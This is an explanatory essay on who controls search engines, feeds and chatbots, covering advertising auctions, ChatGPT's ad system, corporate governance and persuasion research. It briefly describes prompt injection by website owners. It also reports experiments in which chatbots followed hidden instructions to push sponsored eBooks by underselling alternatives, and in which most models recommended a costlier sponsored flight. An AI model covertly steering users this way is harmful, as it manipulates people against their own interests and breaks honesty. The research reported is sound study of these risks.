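# Who controls what search engines, feeds and chatbots tell people: advertising, manipulation and propaganda

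## What are information-access systems, and who controls them?

An information-access system is a service people use to find information, such as a search engine, a social media feed or an AI chatbot. People have published far more on almost any subject than anyone could read, so every such service has to rank some things above others and leave most out. A controller is a person, company or government that can decide what the service shows or says. A few companies, and whoever can give those companies orders, control the largest services.

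The philosopher Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that deciding what other people may know is one way of having power over them. He measures such power by its degree (how much A can do to B), its scope (how much of B's life it touches) and its concentration (how many people A has it over). Even a low degree of power can matter. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which someone can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent. To put numbers on his example, if ten million voters were split evenly and one in 200 voters on one side switched, those 25,000 people would create a gap of 50,000 votes. The example assumes that the nudges work and all push the same way, and only experiments can show whether they do.

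### A list, a feed and a single answer

Suppose a government proposes a yearly tax of 2% on fortunes above $50 million, and a voter wants to know: "Is this tax fair?"

A traditional search engine returns a list of links. The company that runs it decides their order, which matters, but a finance ministry, a business lobby and a trade union may all appear on the same page under their own names. A voter can open two of these sources and see that they disagree.

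Users of a feed usually don't ask a question. The system ranks posts, largely by predicting what each user will watch or respond to, so a clip about the tax may appear between a football goal and a cousin's wedding. Every user gets a different selection, which makes it hard for an outsider to know what anyone saw. But each post still has an author, whom the voter can look up and decide whether to trust.

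A chatbot writes a single answer in one voice. It uses a language model, an AI system that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. In *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) point out that when a chatbot draws on the web, the model comes between the reader and the pages, and the reader relies on it to judge whether a page is relevant and trustworthy. They compare this to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time someone passes it on.

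This makes the answer hard to compare with anything, because no other answer appears beside it on the screen. The wording depends on the user's phrasing and the earlier conversation, so two neighbours who ask about the same tax have no common text to argue over, unlike two readers of the same newspaper. Omissions are a worse problem, because a voter who reads three good paragraphs on how hard it is to value private companies cannot tell that the model might have written a fourth on inequality.

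Links to sources help if people follow them. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of people across 27 countries and territories say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The percentages include people who never use chatbots for news, and only 9% of the sample use them that way. Among those who do, about four in ten say they always or often click through. People may well overstate how often they click, but these figures are not evidence that chatbot users are unusually incurious. They are more likely than search or social media users to say they click to verify something.

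Before clicking through to a source, or instead of doing so, a third of people who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable. If whoever controls the chatbot has skewed its answers, asking it does not give users an independent check.

### Where a controller can act on a chatbot

The tax question passes through several stages before an answer appears, and a controller can interfere at each.

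To build a chatbot, a developer first gathers an enormous collection of writing and trains a model to continue it. If the collection holds many columns against wealth taxes and few in favour, the chatbot's answers may lean the same way even if nobody intended it. A consistent lean in what a source covers, omits or favours is called a slant. Steering means deliberately making a system favour a product, person or view for the controller's sake rather than the user's. A controller could steer a chatbot by dropping a newspaper from the training text, for example, but this is slow and expensive, and its effect on any one question is hard to predict.

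Developers get much more control from post-training, the later stage in which they teach the model how to behave and what counts as a good answer. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. If these raters prefer answers that explain why economists disagree, the chatbot will behave differently than if they prefer answers that give a verdict. Mitra and colleagues observe that the method assumes some idea of desirable values, which the developer has to supply. They accept that somebody has to moderate what these systems produce, but they object to developers doing it alone, without outside oversight. Developers probably can't avoid the choice altogether, since even a chatbot that declines to say whether a tax is fair is following somebody's idea of good behaviour.

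Developers put some of these ideas into written rules that guide post-training. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A rule might require the model to set out the main positions on contested political questions without giving a verdict. The model's answers then depend heavily on who decides which questions are contested. When a company publishes its rules, outsiders can at least check the chatbot's behaviour against them.

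The system prompt is the easiest place to interfere with a chatbot. It is a set of instructions that a company gives the chatbot before the user's first message, and users do not normally see it. Someone could add "when taxes come up, mention the burden on family businesses" in under a minute. The line would apply to every conversation from then on, and the same person could delete it the next morning.

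If the chatbot then searches the web, the controller can decide which pages it retrieves, putting the ministry's page at the top or leaving out a hostile newspaper. Outsiders can also interfere at this point. Mitra and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which a website's owner plants text that looks like an instruction, and the model may follow it when it reads the page. A lobby group could try this to influence the chatbot's answer to the tax question without the chatbot company knowing.

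Filters come near the end. They are separate programs that check the question or the draft answer and can block it. A controller could, for instance, have the chatbot refuse all questions about the tax in the week before a vote. Lazar treats such refusals as a way of governing users, because they take an option away. Users can at least see a refusal. The last part is the advertising system, which could place a tax adviser's ad below the answer without changing the text, or could let the adviser's payment influence the text.

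Different parties can hold these powers. A bank or newspaper that builds a chatbot on another company's model writes its own system prompt. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its files so that anyone can run or alter it, including by redoing the post-training. No controller has perfect command, because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line instructions. Lazar thinks that when a system is outside its makers' effective control, the system itself may exercise power, and he counts ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. Even so, a company that can rewrite the system prompt at will has enough control to steer a chatbot's answers.

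### Persuasion, manipulation and propaganda

Mitra and colleagues borrow a definition of AI persuasion as "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users". This definition is useful for some purposes but very broad, because it covers both good arguments and manipulation.

Open persuasion gives reasons and does not disguise its aim, as when a voter asks a chatbot for the best case against a wealth tax and the chatbot makes it. Manipulation hides its aim or bypasses a person's judgment. It would be manipulation if the same voter asked for a neutral summary and the chatbot, on its owner's secret instruction, left out the two strongest arguments for the tax, even if every sentence in the summary were accurate.

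Propaganda is organised communication meant to shape mass opinion for a political end, whether its content is true or false. A finance ministry is running propaganda if it has broadcasters, feeds and chatbots all describe a tax as a patriotic duty in the month before a referendum on it, even if the ministry puts its name on every message. If it hides its role, the campaign is also manipulation. A campaign can be both because "manipulation" describes its method, while "propaganda" describes its scale and purpose.

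### How many people these systems reach

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Earlier in the year it had reported more than 900 million for ChatGPT. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The weekly and monthly totals are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts in the monthly figure but may be missing from a weekly one. Many people are presumably counted in both companies' totals.

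Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results, have an even larger audience. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put it at over 2.5 billion monthly users in May. The summaries reach people who never decided to consult a chatbot.

Use of AI assistants is concentrated in two companies, though the leader can change. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that the share of American prompts across seven assistants going to OpenAI's ChatGPT fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while the share going to Google's Gemini rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error. If the estimates are right, the two companies' combined share fell from 87% to 80%, so most of what OpenAI lost went to Google.

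Chatbots are a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's annual survey, which according to the University of Oxford covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette reports no growth in Britain or the United States. Among young people, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest group. Among chatbot users, 44% trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

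Older channels reach more of the same respondents with news. Social media and video networks reach 54%, television 52%, and news organisations' own sites and apps 51%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Anyone who wanted to tilt the day's news in 2026 would reach more people through social media or television than through chatbots. But the 10% covers only standalone chatbots, not AI Overviews, and people who ask a politically charged question, such as whether a tax is fair, might not describe that as getting news.

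### Who can give the order

A company's voting rules determine who can appoint and dismiss its leaders, and these rules vary considerably between companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, through shares that carry ten votes each.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It created five classes of common stock and offered one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A company called Founder LLC owns a single special share with 50.1% of the vote. Its seven members include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and no one else can outvote them (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). This applies to Google, which put about $10 billion into Anthropic's shares in November (Zinner,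 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and to Ben Mann, a co-founder whom the filing leaves out of the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

Yet the seven can elect only three directors, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove the majority of the board. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the trust's members fill their own vacancies, and that if the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their share follows the split among ordinary shareholders. It also reports that for one of the trust's four directors, a board committee can refuse the trust's choice and pass the decision to a vote of the employees. So if Amodei wanted Claude to call the wealth tax unfair, he could give the order, but he would answer to a board whose majority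 neither he nor his co-founders had picked.

Elon Musk alone has the final say over both a major feed, X, and Grok, a chatbot that draws on X's posts. He bought Twitter in 2022 for $44 billion, took it off the stock market, made himself its sole director and renamed it X. His AI company, xAI, developed Grok, built it into X and then bought X in 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, took over the combined business in 2026. Critics have said that Grok's answers reflect his politics.

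Formal power can overstate or understate a person's or group's actual control. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but it took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Outsiders also can't learn from a company's voting rules what a system prompt currently contains.

The most obvious reason to control these systems is revenue. OpenAI's trial of advertising in ChatGPT reached an annual rate of $100 million in under six weeks, and a company can sell influence over an answer as well as the space beside it. An owner may also want to influence users covertly, moving them towards a view, a candidate or a policy. Governments can use the systems for propaganda without owning them. Mitra and colleagues warn that even responsible owners, by holding so much control in one place, become a target for autocratic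 governments that would like to use it.

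## How does advertising change what search engines and chatbots show?

Google's founders argued against advertising in search engines before they had sold any. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described their new search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix they predicted that engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Google now gets most of its revenue from ads, as Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* points out.

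In their best example, a leading search engine of the day failed to return an airline's home page when people searched for the airline by name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad for that same search. A better engine would have put the home page first, and the airline might then have stopped paying. The engine earns more when its free results are poor, so its owners have less reason to fix them, even though nobody is bribing them.

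Brin and Page also feared a cruder bias, in which a search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and slightly lower those of their rivals. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect. They concluded that the world needed a transparent search engine run by academics, though later that year they founded Google as a commercial company.

### Google's ads and their labels

Google launched AdWords, its system for selling ads beside search results, in October 2000. In the launch notice, Google described the ads as "clearly separate from the search results". A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Our approach to advertising* quoted that line 25 years later, when OpenAI made a similar promise.

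Search ads became harder to tell apart from ordinary results. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, told search companies that the features separating the two were getting less noticeable. For years Google had printed the ads at the top of the page on a coloured background, but in 2013 it replaced the colour with a small yellow "Ad" tag beside each one. The tag turned green in 2016, like the web addresses in ordinary results, and by 2020 it was black. In 2022 Google replaced "Ad" with "Sponsored", and in 2025 it grouped text ads under one heading and let users collapse them, so not every change has made ads harder to spot.

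Google says that advertisers cannot buy a higher place in its unpaid results. Ads still affect what people see, because a few at the top of a phone screen push the first unpaid result out of view.

### How a search ad auction works

Each time someone types a query that advertisers want, the search engine runs an auction in a fraction of a second. Suppose someone searches for "life insurance" and the page has room for two ads. Three insurers have told the engine the most they would pay for a click. The engine predicts how often people would click on each ad and multiplies that rate by the insurer's bid. The resulting score is roughly what the engine could expect to earn from showing the ad once.

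| Insurer | Highest bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score | Place | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | $3 | 4% | 12 cents | first | $2.00 |
| Ash | $4 | 2% | 8 cents | second | $2.50 |
| Cedar | $5 | 1% | 5 cents | none | – |

Cedar bids the most but gets nothing, because few people would click on its ad. Birch wins and pays only enough to match the score of the insurer below it. Ash scored 8 cents, so Birch pays $2.00, since 4% of $2.00 is 8 cents. This is a second-price auction, weighted by the predicted click rate. The weighting protects users somewhat, because an ad that few people want to click on is expensive to place.

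It also lets the engine raise prices in a way advertisers cannot see. If the engine treats Ash's click rate as 2.5%, Ash's score rises to 10 cents and Birch has to pay $2.50. That is 25% more than before, although no insurer changed its bid. To Birch, it looks as if a rival had bid more.

In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had made adjustments of this kind. Its staff had tuned the ad auction with what they called "pricing knobs", one of which narrowed the gap between the leading ad's score and the runner-up's. Mehta found that Google could raise prices this way without losing much business and without considering what its rivals charged. He ruled that the company, which handled almost 90% of American searches, had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear beside results. Google has appealed.

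The ruling on ad prices concerns harm to advertisers. More important for users, Mehta also found that Google had studied in 2020 what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, and had concluded that it would not lose search revenue. Brin and Page had worried about an incentive to neglect quality. Competition should keep that incentive in check, but by Google's own estimate it did not.

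### Paid medical results on Baidu

Wei Zexi, a Chinese student, had synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer. When standard treatments failed, he searched on Baidu, the country's largest search engine. Baidu auctioned places among its results and marked them with a small label. Near the top, Wei found an armed police hospital in Beijing that offered an immunotherapy. His family spent more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on the treatment, but it did not work. Wei later learned that doctors in the United States had given up on it. He described all this on a question-and-answer site before he died in April 2016, aged 21.

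Chinese regulators investigated within weeks. They concluded that Baidu's paid listings had influenced Wei's choice of hospital and that the company gave too much weight to payment when ranking results. They told Baidu to consider advertisers' credibility, label paid results clearly and limit them to 30% of a page.

The hospital's official status and a doctor's appearance on state television also reassured the family, and Wei might well have died whatever he had read. But auctioning ads makes this sort of harm more likely. A clinic that sells a costly, useless treatment can afford to pay more for a click than an honest hospital that would tell most callers it cannot help them. Weighting bids by click rates doesn't solve the problem, since desperate patients will click on the clinic's ad.

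### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Under this policy, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe may see an ad for a meal kit, but a voter who asks whether a wealth tax is fair should see no ad.

ChatGPT shows ads as labelled cards below its answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account of how those ads are selected. One system writes the answer. A second system, with its own models and code, looks for ads that might fit by turning the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a computer find texts with similar meanings. A language model trained for the job uses the conversation to select candidates, and filters remove ads that break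 a rule or have spent their budget. An auction then determines which ad wins and what the advertiser pays. A final check can still block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

ChatGPT's ad auction resembles the one for life insurance. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers write a short "context hint" describing the conversations in which their product would be useful, since they cannot buy keywords, and OpenAI decides what matches. If users leave personalisation on, the system also uses information from outside the current conversation, such as past chats. Advertisers do not see the chats, only totals such as the number of views and clicks.

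OpenAI's central promise, which it calls "answer independence", is that ads do not influence what ChatGPT says. The design partly supports this promise, because no advertiser's bid enters the system that writes the answer. However, a separate language model writes a neutral introduction for each ad, according to EconoTimes.

### Auctions for the words of an answer

Researchers have also designed auctions that would sell influence over the text itself. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed one in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. In this design every advertiser has its own model, and the auction averages the models' probabilities, giving more weight to higher bidders.

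In the proposed auction, a hotel and an airline might both bid to influence a paragraph about Hawaii. Suppose the hotel's model gives the word "resort" a 60% chance of coming next, and the airline's model gives it 10%. If the hotel bids twice as much as the airline, its model gets two thirds of the weight, and the chance of "resort" is two thirds of 60% plus one third of 10%, or about 43%. The auction repeats this for every word. Its payment rule is modelled on a second-price auction, so that advertisers pay for the influence they get.

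*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less radical approach, which auctions off segments of an answer, such as a sentence or a paragraph. Each advertiser's chance of winning a segment is proportional to its bid multiplied by its relevance. The model then mentions the winner's product in that segment. If one tent maker bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 and another bids $2 with a relevance of 0.9, their scores are 2.0 and 1.8, so the first wins about 53% of the time.

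A company could label a sponsored sentence. In the first design, however, both bids slightly change the odds of every word, so no particular word can be attributed to the hotel, and it is hard to see what the company could label.

Both designs are research proposals, and OpenAI cannot use either in ChatGPT's answers if it keeps its promise. Search engines use auctions like the one for life insurance, and OpenAI uses a version of them for its cards. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers, adds that Google places ads in its AI Overviews and Microsoft places them in its chatbot, Copilot, while the AI search company Perplexity has given up advertising.

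### From an American test to 89 countries

Before OpenAI started showing ads, Sam Altman stopped work on them in early December 2025 as part of an internal "code red", according to the trade publication PPC Land. Later that month The Information reported that the company was considering several formats. A summary on Growl's company blog says these included sponsored content within the answer, so that a question about mascara might bring up the retailer Sephora.

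OpenAI chose a more cautious format. It announced the labelled cards on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Goldman (2026) noted in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand views. In May OpenAI let businesses buy ads themselves and pay per click, which opened the programme to much smaller firms.

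OpenAI extended ChatGPT ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in April, then to Britain, Japan and South Korea in June, and to Brazil, Mexico and most of Europe in August. On 31 August, it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion and that ads were on sale in more than 40 countries. By 21 October, ads were on sale in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

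An annual rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a similar projection, so $1 billion a year means about $83 million a month. OpenAI set goals of $2.5 billion in actual revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030 (Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026)). The programme was less than seven months old at the end of August, so it had brought in less than $600 million by then, unless its rate had been higher earlier in the year. To reach the 2026 goal, OpenAI would have needed more than $475 million a month from September to December, nearly six times the August rate.

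### What a click is worth

Advertisers may not keep paying current prices for ChatGPT ads. Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management compared paid visits to online shops in the United States. They found that a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 in sales on average, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad, as Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*.

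A shop that wants the same return from both should therefore pay 36% as much for the ChatGPT click. Kaiser and Schulze put that price at about $0.26. The largest account whose costs are public paid $1.72 per click. At that price, an average shop would get about 52 cents in sales for each dollar spent on ads, before the cost of the goods.

That is a single account and may not be typical. Some advertisers are probably paying to learn how the new format works, or because they hope first-time buyers will come back. OpenAI mentions a retailer whose ads brought in three times what they cost, but a company naturally picks its best examples. The average shop in the study could match that retailer only if clicks cost about 30 cents.

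If the price per click fell towards $0.26, OpenAI would need many more clicks to earn the same money. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that ads already bring in only about $1 per free user a year, while running the model for that user costs about $5. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply ad revenue of about $40 per free user. The company could show more ads or get people to click more often, but neither would make a click worth more to the shop. Recommending the product inside the answer might, and in experiments chatbots have steered shoppers towards sponsored products this way. Kaiser and Schulze warn that users could lose trust in ChatGPT if it made this change.

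They also looked for signs that the existing cards had put people off. OpenAI introduced ads country by country, so they could compare countries that had ads with the European Union, which had none until two days after their data ended. For each shop, they measured unpaid visits from ChatGPT against unpaid visits from Google. When ads arrived, unpaid visits from ChatGPT fell by an estimated 6 to 8%, although the visitors who still came bought as often as before. Users may have become warier, or some may have clicked on the card instead of an unpaid link. In the second case, shops would be paying for visitors they used to get for free.

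OpenAI has so far tried to make ads more valuable without putting them into answers. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents with some American advertisers. A user who clicks on an ad can chat with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. The conversation is labeled as an ad and stays separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat (최, 2026, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*). Smartly, an advertising technology firm that works with OpenAI, says a similar format on Meta's platforms drives five times as many sales as Meta's basic ads, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*.

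OpenAI treats at least some of its early restrictions on ads as temporary. When the test began, its help pages said that no ads would appear after ChatGPT had generated an image, TechInformed reported. In October the company introduced a visual ad that appears while an image is being made, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). This change doesn't break the promise of answer independence.

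### Who sees the ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa carried out the first detailed audit of these ads, a systematic test from outside the company. Their paper, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026, used 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic make-ups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about three ads per hundred conversations.

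Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. The researchers report an odds ratio of 0.98 for every extra $1,000 of median household income, meaning the odds of seeing an ad were 2% lower. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, so if ads appear in 4 conversations out of 100, the odds are 4 to 96, or about 0.042.

The drops compound, so a $50,000 difference in median income multiplies the odds by 0.98 fifty times, leaving about 36% of the original odds. If an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $40,000 sees an ad in 4% of its conversations, an otherwise similar account from a $90,000 neighbourhood would see one in about 1.5%. Because the published ratio is rounded, the remaining odds could be anywhere from 28% of the original (for a ratio of 0.975) to 47% (for 0.985). The estimate also assumes that each $1,000 has the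 same effect at every level of income.

The audit cannot show what caused the pattern. OpenAI may not have set its system to target poorer users. Advertisers could have chosen to advertise in certain places, or the simulated accounts' conversations could have differed in ways that attracted more ads. The researchers found no statistically significant link with race, but they had too few accounts to rule one out. The gap between rich and poor is probably wider among real users, since people with more money can pay for a plan without ads.

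The researchers also found that the ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, so OpenAI was keeping the part of its promise that users can see for themselves.

### The dispute over carrying ads at all

OpenAI's main argument is that somebody has to pay for free access. Most ChatGPT users do not have a subscription, and ads let the company give them better models and more messages than it otherwise could. Users on the free plan can also turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day. The argument is serious because subscriptions exclude people who cannot afford them, and a person in a poor country may gain far more from a capable chatbot than they lose by scrolling past an ad. The estimate of $1 in revenue against $5 in costs weakens the argument for now, because it suggests that investors and paying customers still cover most of the costs.

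Anthropic announced the opposite policy in February 2026, in a post called *Claude is a space to think*, which said that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. The post gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. A chatbot without ads can explore whether the cause is stress or bad habits, while a company that sells ads also has a reason to care whether the conversation could lead to a purchase. Anthropic thought even ads outside the answer would do harm, because they reward a company for keeping people in the app, and the most helpful conversation may be a short one.

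The policy costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and paying subscribers. Altman replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people. Anthropic could also change the policy, and has promised only to explain its reasons if it does. Neither point addresses the argument about incentives, which resembles the one Brin and Page made about the airline. If ChatGPT's free answer already names the best tent shop, that shop has less reason to buy the ad card underneath.

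Critics doubt that the cards will stay as they are. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* argues that the best ad is one nobody recognises as an ad, and predicts that OpenAI will move in that direction. OpenAI has a good commercial reason not to, because users who stop trusting the answers may leave. But that risk also gives it an incentive to hide any influence it did allow, and outsiders could not easily find out.

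Outsiders can check whether a card has a label. They can also compare the answers given to free and paying users to see whether advertisers' names appear more often in the free ones. That comparison would reveal whether OpenAI was adding sponsors only to free answers. It would miss a change in post-training that made ChatGPT slightly more likely to suggest shopping to everyone, because both groups would be using the same model. OpenAI could make such a change without connecting its ad system to its answers. To rule it out, an inspector would need to see which answers the company rewarded in training and why, and OpenAI holds those records.

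## How well can a chatbot steer a purchase, and do people notice?

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's ads on cards below the answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what could happen if a company had the chatbot itself promote products. They asked 2,012 people in the United States to choose an eBook, and secretly made one book in five "sponsored". When they instructed the chatbot to push the sponsored books, 61% of people chose one, and most of them didn't notice the promotion.

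### The eBook experiment

The participants all read eBooks regularly. Each could pick one title from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle books, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to get it free. Some used a search page like an online shop's. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which showed them five books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five models, assigned at random: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2.

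The software picked the sponsored books at random from those that matched the request, so on average they were no better or worse than the rest. Someone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

The search page listed sponsored books first, without a label. The first version of the chatbot also listed them first but used the catalogue's own descriptions. The second had instructions to push the sponsored books hard and never reveal that they were sponsored. The third pushed just as hard, but participants got a warning in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. The fourth had instructions to persuade without raising suspicion, for instance by describing every book at similar length.

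| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, after being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, hard sell | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot, hard sell with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
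| Chatbot, disguised persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

Placement alone had very little effect. The share of people choosing a sponsored book from the search page was statistically indistinguishable from blind choice, and the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did not reliably beat the search page. The share rose sharply when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, and all five models did so effectively. With those instructions, the share ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but each model had only about 80 participants, too few to rank them.

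To measure detection, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. The detection score is the average share of the books each person named that really were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Under the hard sell, 22% reported bias, and they were usually right about the books. On the search page, 12% reported bias, but their guesses were close to chance, so some people evidently report bias whatever they have seen. Under disguised persuasion, 15% reported bias, which is not reliably more than on the search page and so is weak evidence that people noticed the persuasion.

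### How the models sold the books

The models praised sponsored books lavishly and linked them to tastes the user had mentioned. They also talked down unsponsored books, and under the hard sell they attached caveats or warnings to them more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and many unsponsored books got only a flat line or two. The models rarely made outright false claims.

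Users were most likely to pick a sponsored option in conversations where the model undersold the alternatives most. This is a correlation, because the models' tactics were not assigned in advance, and some users may have prompted both the underselling and the sponsored choice. Underselling still fits the definition of manipulation used here, even though a reader who asks for a thriller and gets four lukewarm descriptions and one glowing one may have read nothing false.

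### What the extra choices are worth

Out of every 1,000 shoppers, 268 would choose a sponsored book with the chatbot that relied on placement, and 612 would with the hard-selling one. The difference is 344, with a margin of error from about 250 to 430. If publishers paid 50 cents each time someone chose their book, the company's income from those shoppers would rise from $134 to $306. To get that increase, the company would only have to rewrite the system prompt and let the model write the descriptions. A company might be tempted to do this, since Kaiser and Schulze estimate that ads bring in about $1 a year per free ChatGPT user.

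Participants could swap their chosen book for $1, and in every version most did, so counting choices overstates sales. Among those who had used the placement-only chatbot, 30% kept the book, compared with 38% after the hard sell, a difference that could be due to chance. If people who chose sponsored books kept them as often as others in their group, 1,000 shoppers would keep about 81 sponsored books after using the placement-only chatbot and 230 after the hard sell. The hard sell would then add about 150 sponsored books rather than 344, still nearly tripling the number kept.

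The disguised chatbot would produce 407 sponsored choices per 1,000 shoppers, while the one with labels and a warning would produce 555. So a company that cared only about one shopping session would do better to label its sponsors and sell hard than to hide them and sell gently.

Steering buyers this way might lose some goodwill later. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups. Most people had already taken the dollar instead, so the drop was larger as a share of those who had kept a book. In the hard-sell group, about 152 of 404 had kept their book, and 26 of them, roughly one in six, now gave it up, while five people switched the other way. On the search page, 10 of about 133 gave theirs up. The labels and the warning made no difference to this drop,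 so people apparently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

### What a free book cannot show

Most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, so they probably had not thought hard about the choice. They were also choosing among books that suited their request about equally well. Following the chatbot's suggestion left them almost no worse off and may have saved them some effort. The experiment shows that a chatbot can sway a choice between similar options, but not that it can persuade someone to accept a worse deal on something important, such as a mortgage.

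People check more when they spend their own money. They read reviews, compare prices or ask a friend, whereas Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. But many expensive purchases, such as insurance, are rare and poorly understood, so people may rely on advice more than they would when choosing a novel. A real advertiser would also aim its product at likely buyers, while the experiment assigned sponsorship at random. I expect a smaller effect on most expensive purchases, but even a much smaller effect could matter to someone choosing a pension.

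### A dearer flight

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which following the sponsor clearly costs the user money. They set up 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking site, helping a user who needed to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model could suggest a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. The system prompt contained a mild request: "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". Two rewordings of this request made no significant difference.

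Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight, which was more expensive, over half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. These differences show how much the developer's training determines whether a chatbot favours the site or the customer. A travel site may reasonably promote its partners, and a model that does what the site asks is not malfunctioning, but this site had not told the models to recommend the more expensive flight regardless.

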